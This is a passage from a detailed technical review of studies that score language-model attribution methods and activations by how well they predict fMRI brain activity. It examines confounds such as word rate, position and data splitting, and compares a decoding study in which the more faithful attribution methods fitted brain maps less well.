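The comparison used only voxels that every method predicted better than chance. Each voxel was tested for any difference among the methods, and then the methods were compared in pairs. These tests treat the listeners as the sample. But everyone who heard Pie Man has the same attributions, so if a method's scores for that story happen to suit the brain data, the same chance advantage recurs in all of its listeners. A difference between two methods can therefore be highly significant across 86 people and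 still disappear with a new story. The ranking used only four stories, and the same 18 people heard two of them.

The result also fits poorly with the Italian study, in which Russo and colleagues found no effect of saliency anywhere with 15 seconds of context, much more than ten words. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Rahimi and colleagues kept the scores for the ten positions separate, let the regression determine the delays and analysed voxels instead of larger regions. They also had no reversed story for comparison. A response to the mere timing of speech sounds would largely cancel out in the Italian comparison, but it would count towards Rahimi and colleagues' brain scores, which were highest in a region that responds to sound.

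### Attributions against activations

Rahimi and colleagues also scored the models' activations. Attributions scored higher than activations in primary auditory cortex, but lower in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, which help process the structure and meaning of sentences. In the early version of the paper, they suggest that attributions capture local changes in the input, which matter most to the early stages of hearing.

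That may be right, but the two sets of features differ in much more than being attributions or activations:

| | Attributions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | 10 words | up to 1,024 tokens (2,048 for Phi-2) |
| Numbers per word | 10 | 768 to 4,096 |
| Part of the model | from input to output | one middle layer |
| Affected by later words | yes, up to ten | no |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Any of these differences could move the score.

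The choice of layer probably matters most in auditory cortex. Rahimi and colleagues used GPT-2's layer 8 because earlier studies had found that it fits the brain best, but those studies were not looking for the best layer for auditory cortex. Binhuraib and colleagues chose the best GPT-2 layer for each region separately. They found that layer 6 was best for the brain's language areas and layer 0, the very start of the model, was best for primary auditory cortex. This makes sense because layer 0 represents little more than which word it is, which largely determines how the word sounds. So in auditory cortex, the attributions may have beaten one of GPT-2's weaker layers. It is not yet known whether they would also beat layer 0, but testing this would take only computation.

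A story with 282 scans may also be too short to estimate the regression weights for GPT-2's activations well, even with a ridge penalty. With the current scan and the six before it, the activations make 5,376 columns, while ten scores per word make 70. In the early version of the paper, Rahimi and colleagues left the activations at full size and reduced only a third feature set, the models' attention weights, to 20 principal components. Attention weights record how strongly a model links each token to the others, and the components are the 20 combinations of them that vary most over the story.

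Reducing the activations in the same way would leave 140 columns and make the comparison with attributions more even, but the activations could then predict brain activity less well. The reduction keeps only the first 20 components, the ones that vary most over a story, and these are not necessarily the ones that auditory cortex responds to. A fairer reduction would use the training data to pick the components that best predict the voxel.

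Context length may explain the opposite result, where activations did better. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, asked people to predict the next word of a story and compared their predictions with GPT-2's. The correlation rose from 0.46 when the model had two words of context to 0.79 when it had 100. A model with ten words therefore probably lacks information that listeners use, and this should show in regions that put whole sentences together. The activations were computed with hundreds of words of context, so their advantage in the inferior frontal and angular gyri could come mostly from the longer context.

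But more context doesn't always raise a brain score. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025), an fMRI study of people in conversation, found that prediction accuracy rises with context length and then falls, so it is hard to guess how much the difference between ten words and 1,024 tokens raised or lowered the activations' score in any given region. Calculating the activations from the same ten-word windows would remove the problem.

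### Does the format of the scores decide the ranking?

The comparison among the four attribution methods is much cleaner because they share the window, the models, the stories, the number of columns and the regression. That leaves assumption 4, that differences in score between methods come from what the methods capture and not from the format of their output, and there are a few reasons to doubt it here.

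The first step after running most of these methods is to turn a list of numbers for each word into one number. Rahimi and colleagues did this by adding up absolute values for every method except Gradient × Input. For that method they took the square root of the sum of squares, because earlier work had found that it gives better explanations. Take two words with short invented lists of contributions:

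| | Contributions | Sum with signs | Sum of absolute values | Root of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 3 and −3 | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Word B | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

Dropping the signs changes the more important word from Word B to Word A. This is a serious problem for Integrated Gradients because its main advantage, completeness, holds only if the contributions keep their signs. In the example, the signed contributions add up to 4, but their absolute values add up to 10. The version of Integrated Gradients that lost to the gradient methods therefore lacked the property that is supposed to make it better than them. It might have lost anyway, but its low brain score is weak evidence about the method as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it.

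Russo and colleagues divided the scores in each window by their sum, which removed their overall size and kept only how the words compare with one another. The early version of Rahimi and colleagues' paper describes no such division for the four methods. Suppose "house" gets a score of 2 out of a total of 10 in one window and 6 out of a total of 30 in the next. Its share is 20% both times, but its raw score has tripled. Rahimi and colleagues later standardised the columns, but this doesn't remove the difference in size between windows, because it rescales a whole column by the same factor.

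The total for a window can carry information of its own. If the output f(x) is the probability p that the model gives to the next word, then the gradient is

∇p = p ∇(log p)

so, other things being equal, every gradient in the window is small when the model considered the next word unlikely. The features would then contain something like surprisal, and surprisal explained far more of the brain in the Italian study than saliency did. If f(x) is instead the raw score that the model calculates before converting it to a probability, the link is looser, but the totals still vary from one window to the next. This variation will be stronger in some methods than in others. A method could get a higher brain score because its totals follow the difficulty of the text, even if it is no better at telling which words mattered.

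Words that the model splits into several tokens raise a similar problem. Rahimi and colleagues add up the absolute values of the token scores, which can't cancel, so a word with three tokens tends to score higher than a word with one. Words with several tokens are usually long and take longer to say.

The two lower-scoring methods, Integrated Gradients and Erasure, are also the two whose results depend most on a setting. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and Erasure needs a way of removing or masking a word, while the two gradient methods need no such choice. Changing the baseline changes the attributions and therefore the brain score, so one would want to test Integrated Gradients with several baselines before concluding that it fits the brain poorly.

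A fairly simple way to check how much of this matters is to replace each method's scores with their ranks within the window, from 1 to 10, and refit the regressions. Ranks have the same spacing and the same total in every window and for every method. If Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input still came out ahead, the reason could not be the size or spacing of their scores. One could also try both ways of collapsing the lists for each method that produces them. If the order of the methods changed, assumption 4 would fail for this ranking.

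### Scores that depend on later words

When "house" is the first word in the window, its attribution score depends on "to", a word the listener won't hear for another three or four seconds. If the story had gone on with "at dawn" instead of "to buy bread", the score for "house" would have been different. Its activations would have been the same, because GPT-2 calculates them from only the word and the words before it.

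In the early version of the paper, Rahimi and colleagues argue that attributions are a more precise tool than activations for studying how the brain predicts, because each attribution concerns one particular next word. But information about later words can raise a brain score in two ways without the brain predicting anything.

Features that contain information about the words after "house" may help predict the fMRI reading for "house" simply because fMRI is slow. By the time the blood response to "house" peaks, the listener has heard the next ten words too, and some of them have begun to affect the reading.

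The other concerns language itself and applies even to much faster recordings. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, used magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from one fraction of a second to the next. They used each word's embedding to predict the brain signal in the two seconds before that word. This worked, especially for words that were easy to predict from their context. Goldstein and colleagues had earlier reported the same two patterns in recordings from electrodes and had taken them as evidence that listeners predict upcoming words. Rahimi and colleagues used the one-second figure from Goldstein and colleagues' study to choose their window.

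Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain signal with things that cannot predict anything. They used a word's embedding to predict the embeddings of the words before it in one test, and the sound of the preceding speech in another. Both patterns appeared again, because neighbouring words carry information about each other in both directions. For example, a regression can use the present word "Holmes" to predict that the previous word was "Sherlock". The effect remained when they left out every pair of words that occurred more than once.

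The same must hold for attributions that depend on a later word. "To" carries information about the words just before it, and so about what the listener was hearing at the time. Such features could therefore get a good brain score whether or not the brain predicts upcoming words. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, Antonello (2026) argues more broadly that encoding results are correlational and can't settle questions about mechanism without experiments that intervene on causes.

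This wouldn't affect the ranking of the four methods if they all let in the same amount of information about later words, but they probably don't. Erasure records how far the output for the later word changes when "house" is removed, while Gradient Norm adds up hundreds of slopes for that output, and there is no reason to expect both to reveal the same amount about which word it was. One way to test this would be to calculate every method's scores for the word the model rates most likely, instead of the word that actually came next. Each score would then depend only on words the narrator had already said at the time of that prediction. Keeping only the score that "house" gets as the last word in the window would remove the later words altogether.

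### What the ranking can mean

Rahimi and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of the four methods, so their experiment can't show whether the methods with high brain scores are also the faithful ones. Of the four methods, only Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input can overlook an important word because of saturation. If saturation is common when language models predict words, the less faithful pair may have received the higher brain scores. Gradient methods also matched brain data well when researchers decoded mental states from brain scans, and there the more faithful methods looked less plausible.

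A more charitable reading is that all four methods accurately measure different things. Listeners' brains might respond to something closer to the sensitivity that Gradient Norm measures than to the effect of removing a word, which Erasure measures. In that case, the ranking would be a finding about the brain and not evidence that Erasure explains GPT-2 poorly.

Choosing between these readings requires a faithfulness test on the same models and ten-word windows. A removal test would tend to favour Erasure, so if Gradient Norm still won, it would be the first sign that methods with higher brain scores also tend to be more faithful to these models. The ranking is useful for choosing a method to predict auditory cortex activity from GPT-2, but there is no reason yet to prefer the winners for explaining why GPT-2 expected "and" after "house".

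## How much of the score comes from word rate and word position

Speaking rate is an obvious threat to assumption 3, that the brain score does not come from a confound. Rahimi and colleagues add up the attribution scores of the words in each scan, so their features depend partly on the number of words.

A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the words' scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and don't depend on each other or on n, the number of words in the scan. Then

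variance of the sum = (average of n) × σ² + (variance of n) × μ²

The σ² term comes from differences between words and the μ² term from variation in n, the number of words per scan. *Pie Man* averages 3.4 words per scan. If n has a variance of 1.7 and σ is half of μ (both invented figures), the terms are 0.85μ² and 1.7μ². Variation in word count then accounts for two thirds of the sum's variance, and the sum has a correlation of 0.82 with the number of words.

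The less a method distinguishes between words, the closer its sums come to a word count. In the last layer of a language model, one method hardly distinguishes between words.

### Attribution through one layer

Layer conductance extends Integrated Gradients to the inside of a network. It measures how much of an input's contribution to the output passes through a particular neuron y:

condᵢʸ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

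The baseline x′ and the integral work as in Integrated Gradients. The slope ∂y/∂xᵢ is how much the neuron changes with the input, and ∂f/∂y is how much the output changes with the neuron. Their product is the input's effect on the output through that neuron. Summing these effects over all the neurons in a layer gives the layer's conductance.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, with baselines of 0. Its two neurons are y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, and its output is f = y₁ + 3y₂ = 8. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with 5 and x₂ with 3. Conductance splits the 5 into 2 that passes through y₁ and 3 that passes through y₂, while all of x₂'s contribution passes through y₂.

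Rahimi and colleagues computed conductance with the same ten-word window they used for the other methods, so each word has ten numbers per layer. They fitted a separate encoding model for each layer. In the early version of the paper, which used only GPT-2 for this analysis, the conductance features reached up to 60% of the noise ceiling.

### Important layers and preferred layers

Rahimi and colleagues then compared two ways of ranking GPT-2's 12 layers. For every voxel, they found the preferred layer, meaning the one whose conductance best predicted that voxel's activity. For every word in the stories, they found the layer with the highest conductance for that word. This gave each layer a share of the voxels and a share of the words, and the correlation between these shares across the 12 layers was 0.97.

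They took this as support for the theory that the brain continually predicts upcoming words. Antonello and Huth had objected to that theory's use of language models because the middle layers fit the brain best, while information about the next word is strongest in the final layers. The layers that mattered most for GPT-2's predictions, as measured by conductance, were also the ones that fit most voxels best, which seemed to remove the mismatch.

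In the mid-2026 revision of their paper, Rahimi and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 for GPT-2, 0.84 for Phi-2 and 0.91 for Llama 2. When the first three and last three layers are left out, the correlation falls to 0.45 for Phi-2 and 0.57 for Llama 2. Shared variance therefore falls from 71% to 20% for Phi-2 and from 84% to 33% for Llama 2.

The first and last layers affect the correlation so much because both shares are large there and small in the middle. Suppose the first layer has 25% of the words and 20% of the voxels, the last layer has 35% and 40%, and each of the ten layers between them has 4% of both. The correlation is 0.98, although the ten middle layers are identical and provide no evidence that more important layers fit the brain better.

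The last layer's conductance, averaged over the ten positions, is close to 0.1 for every kind of word. It therefore ranks as the most important layer for any word where every other layer's average is below 0.1, even if it does nothing special with that word. This may be why the early version found that later layers mattered most for function words such as "the" and "of", for which early layers have low conductance.

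The last layer can't fully explain the correlation, which is still 0.92 for Llama 2 when that layer is left out. The early layers also have large shares of both words and voxels, and it is less obvious why.

The revised paper suggests that early layers respond more to the type of word, and that auditory regions also respond to it. Rahimi and colleagues tested this by calculating how sensitive each brain region's preferred early layers were to word type. For GPT-2, sensitivity declined from auditory to higher-order regions, as expected. Llama 2 showed no consistent trend, and Phi-2 showed the opposite trend. They consider the explanation supported for GPT-2 and unresolved for the other two models.

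### A layer that counts words

In the last layer, nearly all the conductance in a window falls on the most recent word. A word's ten scores are therefore close to 0 for the nine windows in which it comes earlier and close to 1 for the window in which it comes last:

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

Suppose a scan contains the four words "behind the house and". Adding up their vectors gives

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4)

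The words "it across the lake" give the same result, as would any other four words in any order. If the scan has n words, the last number is n. The regression adds earlier scans to account for the slow blood response, so its features are the word counts for the current scan and the five before it.

Even so, the last layer is the preferred layer for a large share of voxels in every language region Rahimi and colleagues examined, including auditory cortex. A preference for the last layer's conductance here means little more than that no other layer's conductance predicted the voxel better than a word count did.

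The concentration of conductance on the latest word in the last layer may be accurate, not a failure of the method. A model like GPT-2 keeps a list of activations for each word in the window. Within each layer, a step called attention passes information from the lists of earlier words to those of later ones. The model computes its prediction from the latest word's list alone, so after the last layer's attention step, neurons in the lists for the other nine words cannot affect the prediction.

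Rahimi and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation. It makes sense only if a word's conductance is the total for the neurons at that word's place in the layer. The formula above would instead credit an earlier word with whatever it contributed through the latest word's neurons. In the grandmother story, the list for "house" already contains information about "boat" by the time it reaches the last layer. So the vector (0, …, 0, 1) can correctly show where in the last layer the computation happens, but concluding from it that "boat" didn't matter could be wrong.

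The brain score is the same under either reading. It would also be the same for a program that ran no language model and always gave the latest word a 1 and every other word a 0. That program's output would be roughly correct as a description of GPT-2's last layer and badly wrong as a description of its first, but the regression would receive the same numbers and predict the same voxels equally well. In this case, a high brain score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

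If researchers averaged the scores of the words in each scan instead of adding them up, the last layer's features would no longer reflect the number of words. They would be (0, …, 0, 1) for every scan with any words in it. A feature that almost never changes can't predict anything, so the last layer's brain score should fall to about zero. Comparing sums with averages for the other layers and the four attribution methods would show how much of each one's score comes from counting words.

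### What remains after sound and word rate

The revised paper contains better evidence that attributions capture more than the speed of speech. Rahimi and colleagues built a baseline of 130 features for each scan: the energy of the sound in 128 frequency bands, its overall intensity, and the number of words that began during the scan. They fitted one encoding model with the baseline alone and another with the baseline plus attributions. The difference in explained variance is the part that only the attributions can supply:

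unique variance = R²(baseline + attributions) − R²(baseline)

For example, if the baseline alone has a brain score of 0.30 and the combined features have a score of 0.35, the unique variance is 0.35² − 0.30², or 0.0325. With a noise ceiling of 0.50, any model can explain at most 0.50², or 0.25, of the variance, so the attributions add 13% of the explainable variance.

Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input each explained significant unique variance in higher-order language regions as well as auditory cortex. A method that only tracked word count should explain none, since the baseline already includes word count. This result is the experiment's strongest evidence for assumption 3.

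The attributions also differ between kinds of word, which would not happen with something that only counted words. In all three models, interjections such as "oh" got the highest scores and prepositions the lowest. Nouns and adjectives were in between, and function words were generally near the bottom. The words with the highest scores were mostly at the beginning or end of the window. Rahimi and colleagues say this fits the idea that the unique variance comes from something besides sound, but they did not test the connection.

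There is a way for word rate to get past the control, because ridge regression's penalty puts small sets of features at a disadvantage. The word count is only one of the baseline's 130 features, and if a voxel needs a weight of w on it, the cost is λw². Now add ten attribution columns, and suppose for simplicity that each is an exact copy of the word count. The regression can spread the weight over 11 columns and make the same prediction at a cost of

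11 × λ(w/11)² = λw²/11

The combined model can therefore use word rate with one eleventh of the penalty, so it may predict better even if the attributions add no new information. Real attribution columns only resemble the word count, so the penalty would fall by less. The shared penalty could also hide some of the information that attributions do add, by shrinking their weights. Banded ridge regression avoids both problems by giving each set of features its own penalty.

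Several other controls are missing:

- Rahimi and colleagues did not repeat the 130-feature control for each layer's conductance. They showed by derivation that the last layer counts words, and they give the cost of computation as the reason for not testing every layer.
- The baseline doesn't include how long the words are, how common they are or how many are content words. Content words tend to be longer and rarer than function words, so attributions could add variance just by separating the two.
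- They did not use the baseline when they compared attributions with activations. The advantage of attributions in auditory cortex could therefore still come partly from sound or word rate. They did reduce the activations to 20 components, which lowered the activations' scores slightly and extended the attributions' advantage to four of the nine regions.
- They ran no test with attributions that leave out later words, and they call it an open question whether those words are a confound.

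### Shuffled scans and the position of a sentence

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the article that helps to date the revision, criticizes the wider field, but mainly a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues that tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. That study found that GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, explained all of the explainable variance in one set. It also found that models better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, and that even untrained models did surprisingly well.

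The same group (Feghhi, Hadidi and Song) had raised the problem in 2024. They analysed recordings of people reading short passages and found that three simple features explained most of the brain scores of trained models: the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers in every context. They replaced each pronoun with the noun it referred to before looking up the embeddings. Features for the sense of a word in context and for sentence structure added only a little.

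Hadidi and colleagues extended this work to all three sets of recordings and many more models. They also criticised the practice of randomly assigning scans or sentences to training and test data, which lets a model benefit from the similarity of neighbouring scans. To measure how much this helps, they built features that contain no information about the words and are similar only for moments close together in time within the same passage, sentence or story.

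With random splits, these features predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the researchers kept whole passages, sentences or stories together, the features predicted nothing, as the design guarantees, while GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero.

They also measured how much of what GPT2-XL explains a simpler set of features can explain too:

share covered = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

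Suppose GPT2-XL explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.8%, and the two together explain 3.2%. GPT2-XL adds 0.4 percentage points to the simple features, so the simple features account for 87% of what GPT2-XL explains (1 − 0.4/3.0).

For the comparison without random splits, the simple features were word rate and position, such as whether a sentence comes first or third in its passage. For the passages, the researchers also added static embeddings, which improved the predictions there.

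| | Passages | Single sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10, reading | 5, reading | 5, listening |
| Recording | fMRI | electrodes | fMRI |
| Share of trained GPT2-XL covered by closeness in time, random splits | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Share of trained GPT2-XL covered by position, word rate and (for passages) static embeddings | over 85% | over 80% | nearly 100% |
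| Share of untrained GPT2-XL covered by position and word rate | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |
| Where trained GPT2-XL added to the simple features | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | no regions |

The brain responses may still be related to language despite these figures. During the single sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier research linked this rise to building up meaning. A word-position feature predicts the rise well but doesn't show what causes it. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't separate a response to position from a response to linguistic content that changes with position.

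The simple features may also have had an advantage because the recordings are short and come from few people, which makes it hard to fit a model with 1,600 activations per layer. For the stories, GPT2-XL explained so little variance that the percentage of it covered by the simple features is unstable. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings, and note that studies with longer and more natural stories often find higher brain scores for models that predict the next word better.

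The criticism of random splits does not apply to the explanation study's final scores, because Rahimi and colleagues tested each encoding model on a continuous stretch of the story. But they chose the ridge penalty by leaving out one training scan at a time, and each of those scans had close neighbours in the rest of the training data. This can make too weak a penalty look good. The effect would be largest for the features with the most columns, so the procedure may have lowered the activations' scores relative to those of attributions.

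Position in the story is probably a smaller problem in Rahimi and colleagues' recordings than in those Hadidi and colleagues analysed. Earlier research found a position signal in roughly the first 100 seconds of a story. Hadidi and colleagues' recordings include eight stories, so a model can learn the signal at the start of one story and use it at the start of another. Rahimi and colleagues had a single story for each group that heard *Pie Man* or *Shapes*. When they tested a model on the first fifth of *Pie Man*, about 84 seconds, they had fitted it on later scans, after most of the signal had faded.

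A ten-word window also contains no direct information about how far the story has gone, whereas activations with up to 1,024 tokens of context can. A position signal is therefore more likely to help the activations than the attributions. Still, a column for the time since the story began would be easy to add to the baseline and worth adding, particularly because the recordings had not been filtered to remove slow drifts.

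Hadidi and colleagues' results also suggest that layer preferences depend on how the data are split. For the passages, they scored each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers with random splits and again with whole passages kept together, which is the better method. The two sets of scores had a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the activations of a sentence's words were combined. Early and late layers scored higher with random splits, while middle layers scored higher when passages were kept whole. Rahimi and colleagues found a preference for early and late layers without using random splits, so their result must have another cause. Word counting is a plausible cause of the preference for the last layer.

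### What an untrained model can predict

Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models, whose weights are random, still predicted brain activity fairly well. They suggested that the design of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, might itself make a model's computations more brain-like.

Position and word rate offer a simpler explanation of why untrained models predict brain activity. A model with random weights still receives each word's position in the text, and adding up its activations over a longer sentence tends to produce larger numbers. In Hadidi and colleagues' analysis, position and word rate accounted for nearly everything that untrained GPT2-XL explained, and adding the untrained model did not improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or region.

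The last layer's conductance scores fall on the latest word because of the order of the steps in the network, which training does not change. A GPT-2 with random weights, whose predictions are worthless, should therefore produce the same word counter as the trained one.

Attributions from an untrained model could also reflect word count, because all four methods produce mostly positive sums that grow with the number of words. Rahimi and colleagues did not test an untrained model, which would give a useful baseline. If attributions from a GPT-2 with random weights reached 50% of the noise ceiling in auditory cortex, the 60% reached by the trained models would be much less impressive. Researchers already use random weights to test attribution methods without brain data, so the models and code exist.

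Some evidence suggests that training matters for activations. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that correlations between models' activations and fMRI responses persisted with fewer features and a different similarity measure, and were specific to models trained on human language. A word count is available to any model that reads the same text, whatever its training, so it can't easily explain why these models differ from the others. This supports the claim that models learn something relevant to the brain, but it doesn't show that attributions identify what they learn.

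### An audit in which every model failed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) introduces L-PACT, a stricter test of brain scores in which a model must pass every part. The model's features must predict brain activity better than several controls do, and their pattern of fit across brain sites must resemble the pattern between one site and the others. Removing a particular kind of information, such as surprisal, must harm the predictions it should harm, and the fit must be good relative to the reliability of the recordings.

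Jia applied L-PACT to the activations of six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2. The main data were three sets of electrical or magnetic brain recordings from 30 participants in total. The controls included random features with the same number of columns, random features that change as slowly as the real ones, and each model's features shifted in time so they no longer matched the story. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any part of the test.

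The procedure can produce a positive result. When Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, the signal passed every part of the procedure. In one of the three sets of recordings, brain activity from one session also matched the pattern of another session in 744 of 864 comparisons, so at least some of the recordings contained a stable signal.

The prediction results are weaker evidence against language models than they appear. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple features, but only 35 had a brain score above zero. At least 161 of the 196 therefore came from models that predicted nothing and only did less badly than the baseline. When a pipeline rarely gives any model a positive score, low scores may reflect the pipeline or the data more than the models.

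The comparison with controls was also hard to pass for reasons that have little to do with brains. A model had to beat the best of up to eight controls, and the best of eight noisy scores tends to be high by luck. If eight controls have true scores of 0 and each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will average about 0.028, so a model with a true score of 0.02 would lose more often than not. One control swaps the labels of a model's layers, and a neighbouring layer may well carry much of the same information about language. Jia acknowledges that the procedure is conservative and that its controls can capture real language-related activity.

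L-PACT's results also can't be used to judge the explanation study, because L-PACT tested activations rather than attributions and left Narratives, the dataset that Rahimi and colleagues used, out of its main analysis. The Narratives data available to Jia covered only two participants and had no controls.

Some of Jia's controls would still be worth borrowing. To check for a chance match between a story's attributions and the brain response its listeners share, researchers could shift the attributions by a minute or more and refit the regressions, repeating this for many different shifts. The real score should be higher than nearly all of the shifted ones. Shifting keeps the number of columns and the slow changes in the features, but it breaks the features' connection with both the words the listener heard and the word rate. Because it breaks the connection with word rate, this check would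 supplement the 130-feature baseline, not replace it.

### From a metric to a probe

In the early version, Rahimi and colleagues proposed brain alignment "as a metric to evaluate the validity of attribution methods". In the revised version, they propose it as a probe of biological plausibility, meaning here how well explanations predict brain activity, and "not as a standalone metric of explanation quality". They now say a brain score is useful evidence about an attribution method only alongside an independent description of what the method's features contain.

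That is a much weaker claim, and the last layer's conductance shows why the change was necessary. If brain prediction were a metric of validity, this conductance would have scored well in much of the cortex. Rahimi and colleagues found the problem using the model alone, when they averaged the conductance by word type and by position and saw that only position mattered.

Two steps in the revised claim are still unproven. Rahimi and colleagues use the fit to brain activity as a proxy for how plausible people find an explanation, but they call this a hypothesis. They also leave to future work whether methods with higher brain scores are more faithful. Describing the features can reveal a confound, but a method whose features have none could still be wrong about which words the model used.

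## Decoding mental states from brain scans: faithful methods looked less plausible

Testing assumption 5, that a brain-like explanation is more likely to be faithful, requires measuring both brain fit and faithfulness for the same attribution methods. Rahimi and colleagues measured only brain fit. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack had already measured both for nine methods, in a different setting, in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022). They found that the more faithful methods generally gave less biologically plausible explanations. For the journal version, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (2023), they retrained the networks, added a second standard of plausibility, and found the same pattern.

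Their networks are decoders, the reverse of encoding models. They take a brain scan as input and predict what the person was doing or feeling, so the attributions are scores for voxels, not words.

### Three datasets and nine methods

The figures in this table come from the journal version. Accuracy is the average for people whose scans were not used to train the networks.

| Dataset | People | What they did in the scanner | States to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
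|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 44 | tapped fingers, squeezed toes or moved the tongue | 5 | 96.2% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | looked at body parts, faces, places or tools | 4 | 77.8% | 25% |
| Pain and rejection | 58 | felt heat on the forearm, or looked at a photo of an ex-partner | 2 | 89.3% | 50% |

Each trial had a map with one number per voxel, an estimate of how strongly that voxel responded. The decoders were 3D convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole brain to look for patterns. They were small, with three or four convolutional layers and four or eight filters in each. Thomas and colleagues trained ten copies per dataset on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest.

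They then applied attribution methods from three families. Sensitivity analyses measure how much the decoder's output changes when a voxel's value changes slightly. Gradient Analysis takes the absolute value of this slope. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan 50 times and averages the absolute slopes. Guided Backpropagation discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that result by a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer.

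Reference-based attributions compare the scan with a reference input. Integrated Gradients uses two references, an all-zero scan and the average scan, and averages the results. DeepLift measures how much each network unit's activation differs from its activation for the reference input, and traces these differences back to the voxels. DeepLift SHAP repeats this with 50 real scans as references and averages the results.

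Backward decompositions divide the output itself among the voxels. The study used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes each unit's share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get shares of 4 and 2.

The ninth method is Input × Gradient, which the language studies call Gradient × Input. Thomas and colleagues present it as an extension of Gradient Analysis, but its results matched those of the reference-based methods and LRP.

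### How they measured plausibility and faithfulness

In the 2022 version, biological plausibility means similarity to a standard statistical map of which voxels respond in each mental state. A regression produces this map by testing each voxel separately, for example by comparing its activity when people see faces and when they see other pictures. The journal version refers to this property as alignment with other empirical evidence. It adds a second map from NeuroQuery, a program that uses the findings of 13,459 publications to predict where activity will appear for a phrase such as "face perception".

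The similarity measure is mutual information, which is how much one learns about a voxel's value in one map from its value in the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Correlation can miss a relationship that mutual information detects. Suppose a third of the voxels respond more to faces than to other pictures, a third respond less by the same amount, and a third respond equally to both. A decoder can use a drop in activity as well as a rise, so its attribution map might give 1 to every voxel that differs and 0 to the rest. The correlation between the attribution map and the map of response differences is 0, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the maximum possible for this attribution map.

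One drawback is that an attribution map marking only the voxels that respond equally would also score 0.92. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the attribution and response maps using ordinary correlation instead, so this drawback probably didn't affect the ranking.

They measured faithfulness with a removal test. They set the highest-scoring voxels to 0, increased the share of removed voxels from 0% to 50%, and recorded the share at which accuracy first fell to chance. For example, if removing the top 5% of voxels chosen by one method lowers the motor decoder's accuracy to chance (20%), that method is more faithful than one that requires removing the top 30%.

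### No method did well on both

The table gives the verdicts from the journal version, where "yes" means that a method did comparatively well.

| Method | Fits the brain maps | Faithful in the removal test | Passes the randomisation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Analysis | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | no |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes | no | yes |
| Guided GradCAM | yes | no | yes |
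| Input × Gradient | no | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | no |
| DeepLift | no | yes | no |
| DeepLift SHAP | no | yes | yes |
| LRP | no | yes | no |

The five faithful methods all fitted the brain maps less well than four less faithful methods did. In this study, a good fit to the brain was therefore evidence against faithfulness, which is the reverse of assumption 5.

If the two verdicts were unrelated, a split this clean would happen by chance one time in 126. That figure overstates the evidence because the nine methods are not independent, so the study is closer to a comparison of two groups than of nine separate methods. The four sensitivity analyses are all variants of the gradient, and several of the other five are closely related. For example, in a network of standard units with no constant terms, halving the input halves the output. The slope then stays the same from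 zero to the scan, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives exactly the same scores as Input × Gradient. These decoders do have constant terms, so the match isn't exact, but this relationship helps explain why the two methods behaved alike.

The last column gives the results of two randomisation checks. Thomas and colleagues compared each method's maps for the trained decoder with its maps for a network with random weights and for a network trained on shuffled labels. If a method describes what the decoder learned, its maps for the decoder should be very different from its maps for the other two networks. Of the five methods that did well in the removal test, only DeepLift SHAP also did well in these checks. The maps from the other four changed less than those from the best methods.

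### Why a faithful map can look implausible

Thomas and colleagues attribute the trade-off to redundancy. Activity in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so a decoder can ignore many of the voxels that respond to a state. Suppose 100 voxels respond to faces and the decoder uses ten of them. A perfectly faithful map marks only those ten. It therefore misses 90% of the voxels marked by the regression, which tests each voxel separately and marks all 100.

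The maps for face pictures fit this account. Most methods marked the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. The regression also found responses in parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus, and these areas were marked mainly by the sensitivity analyses.

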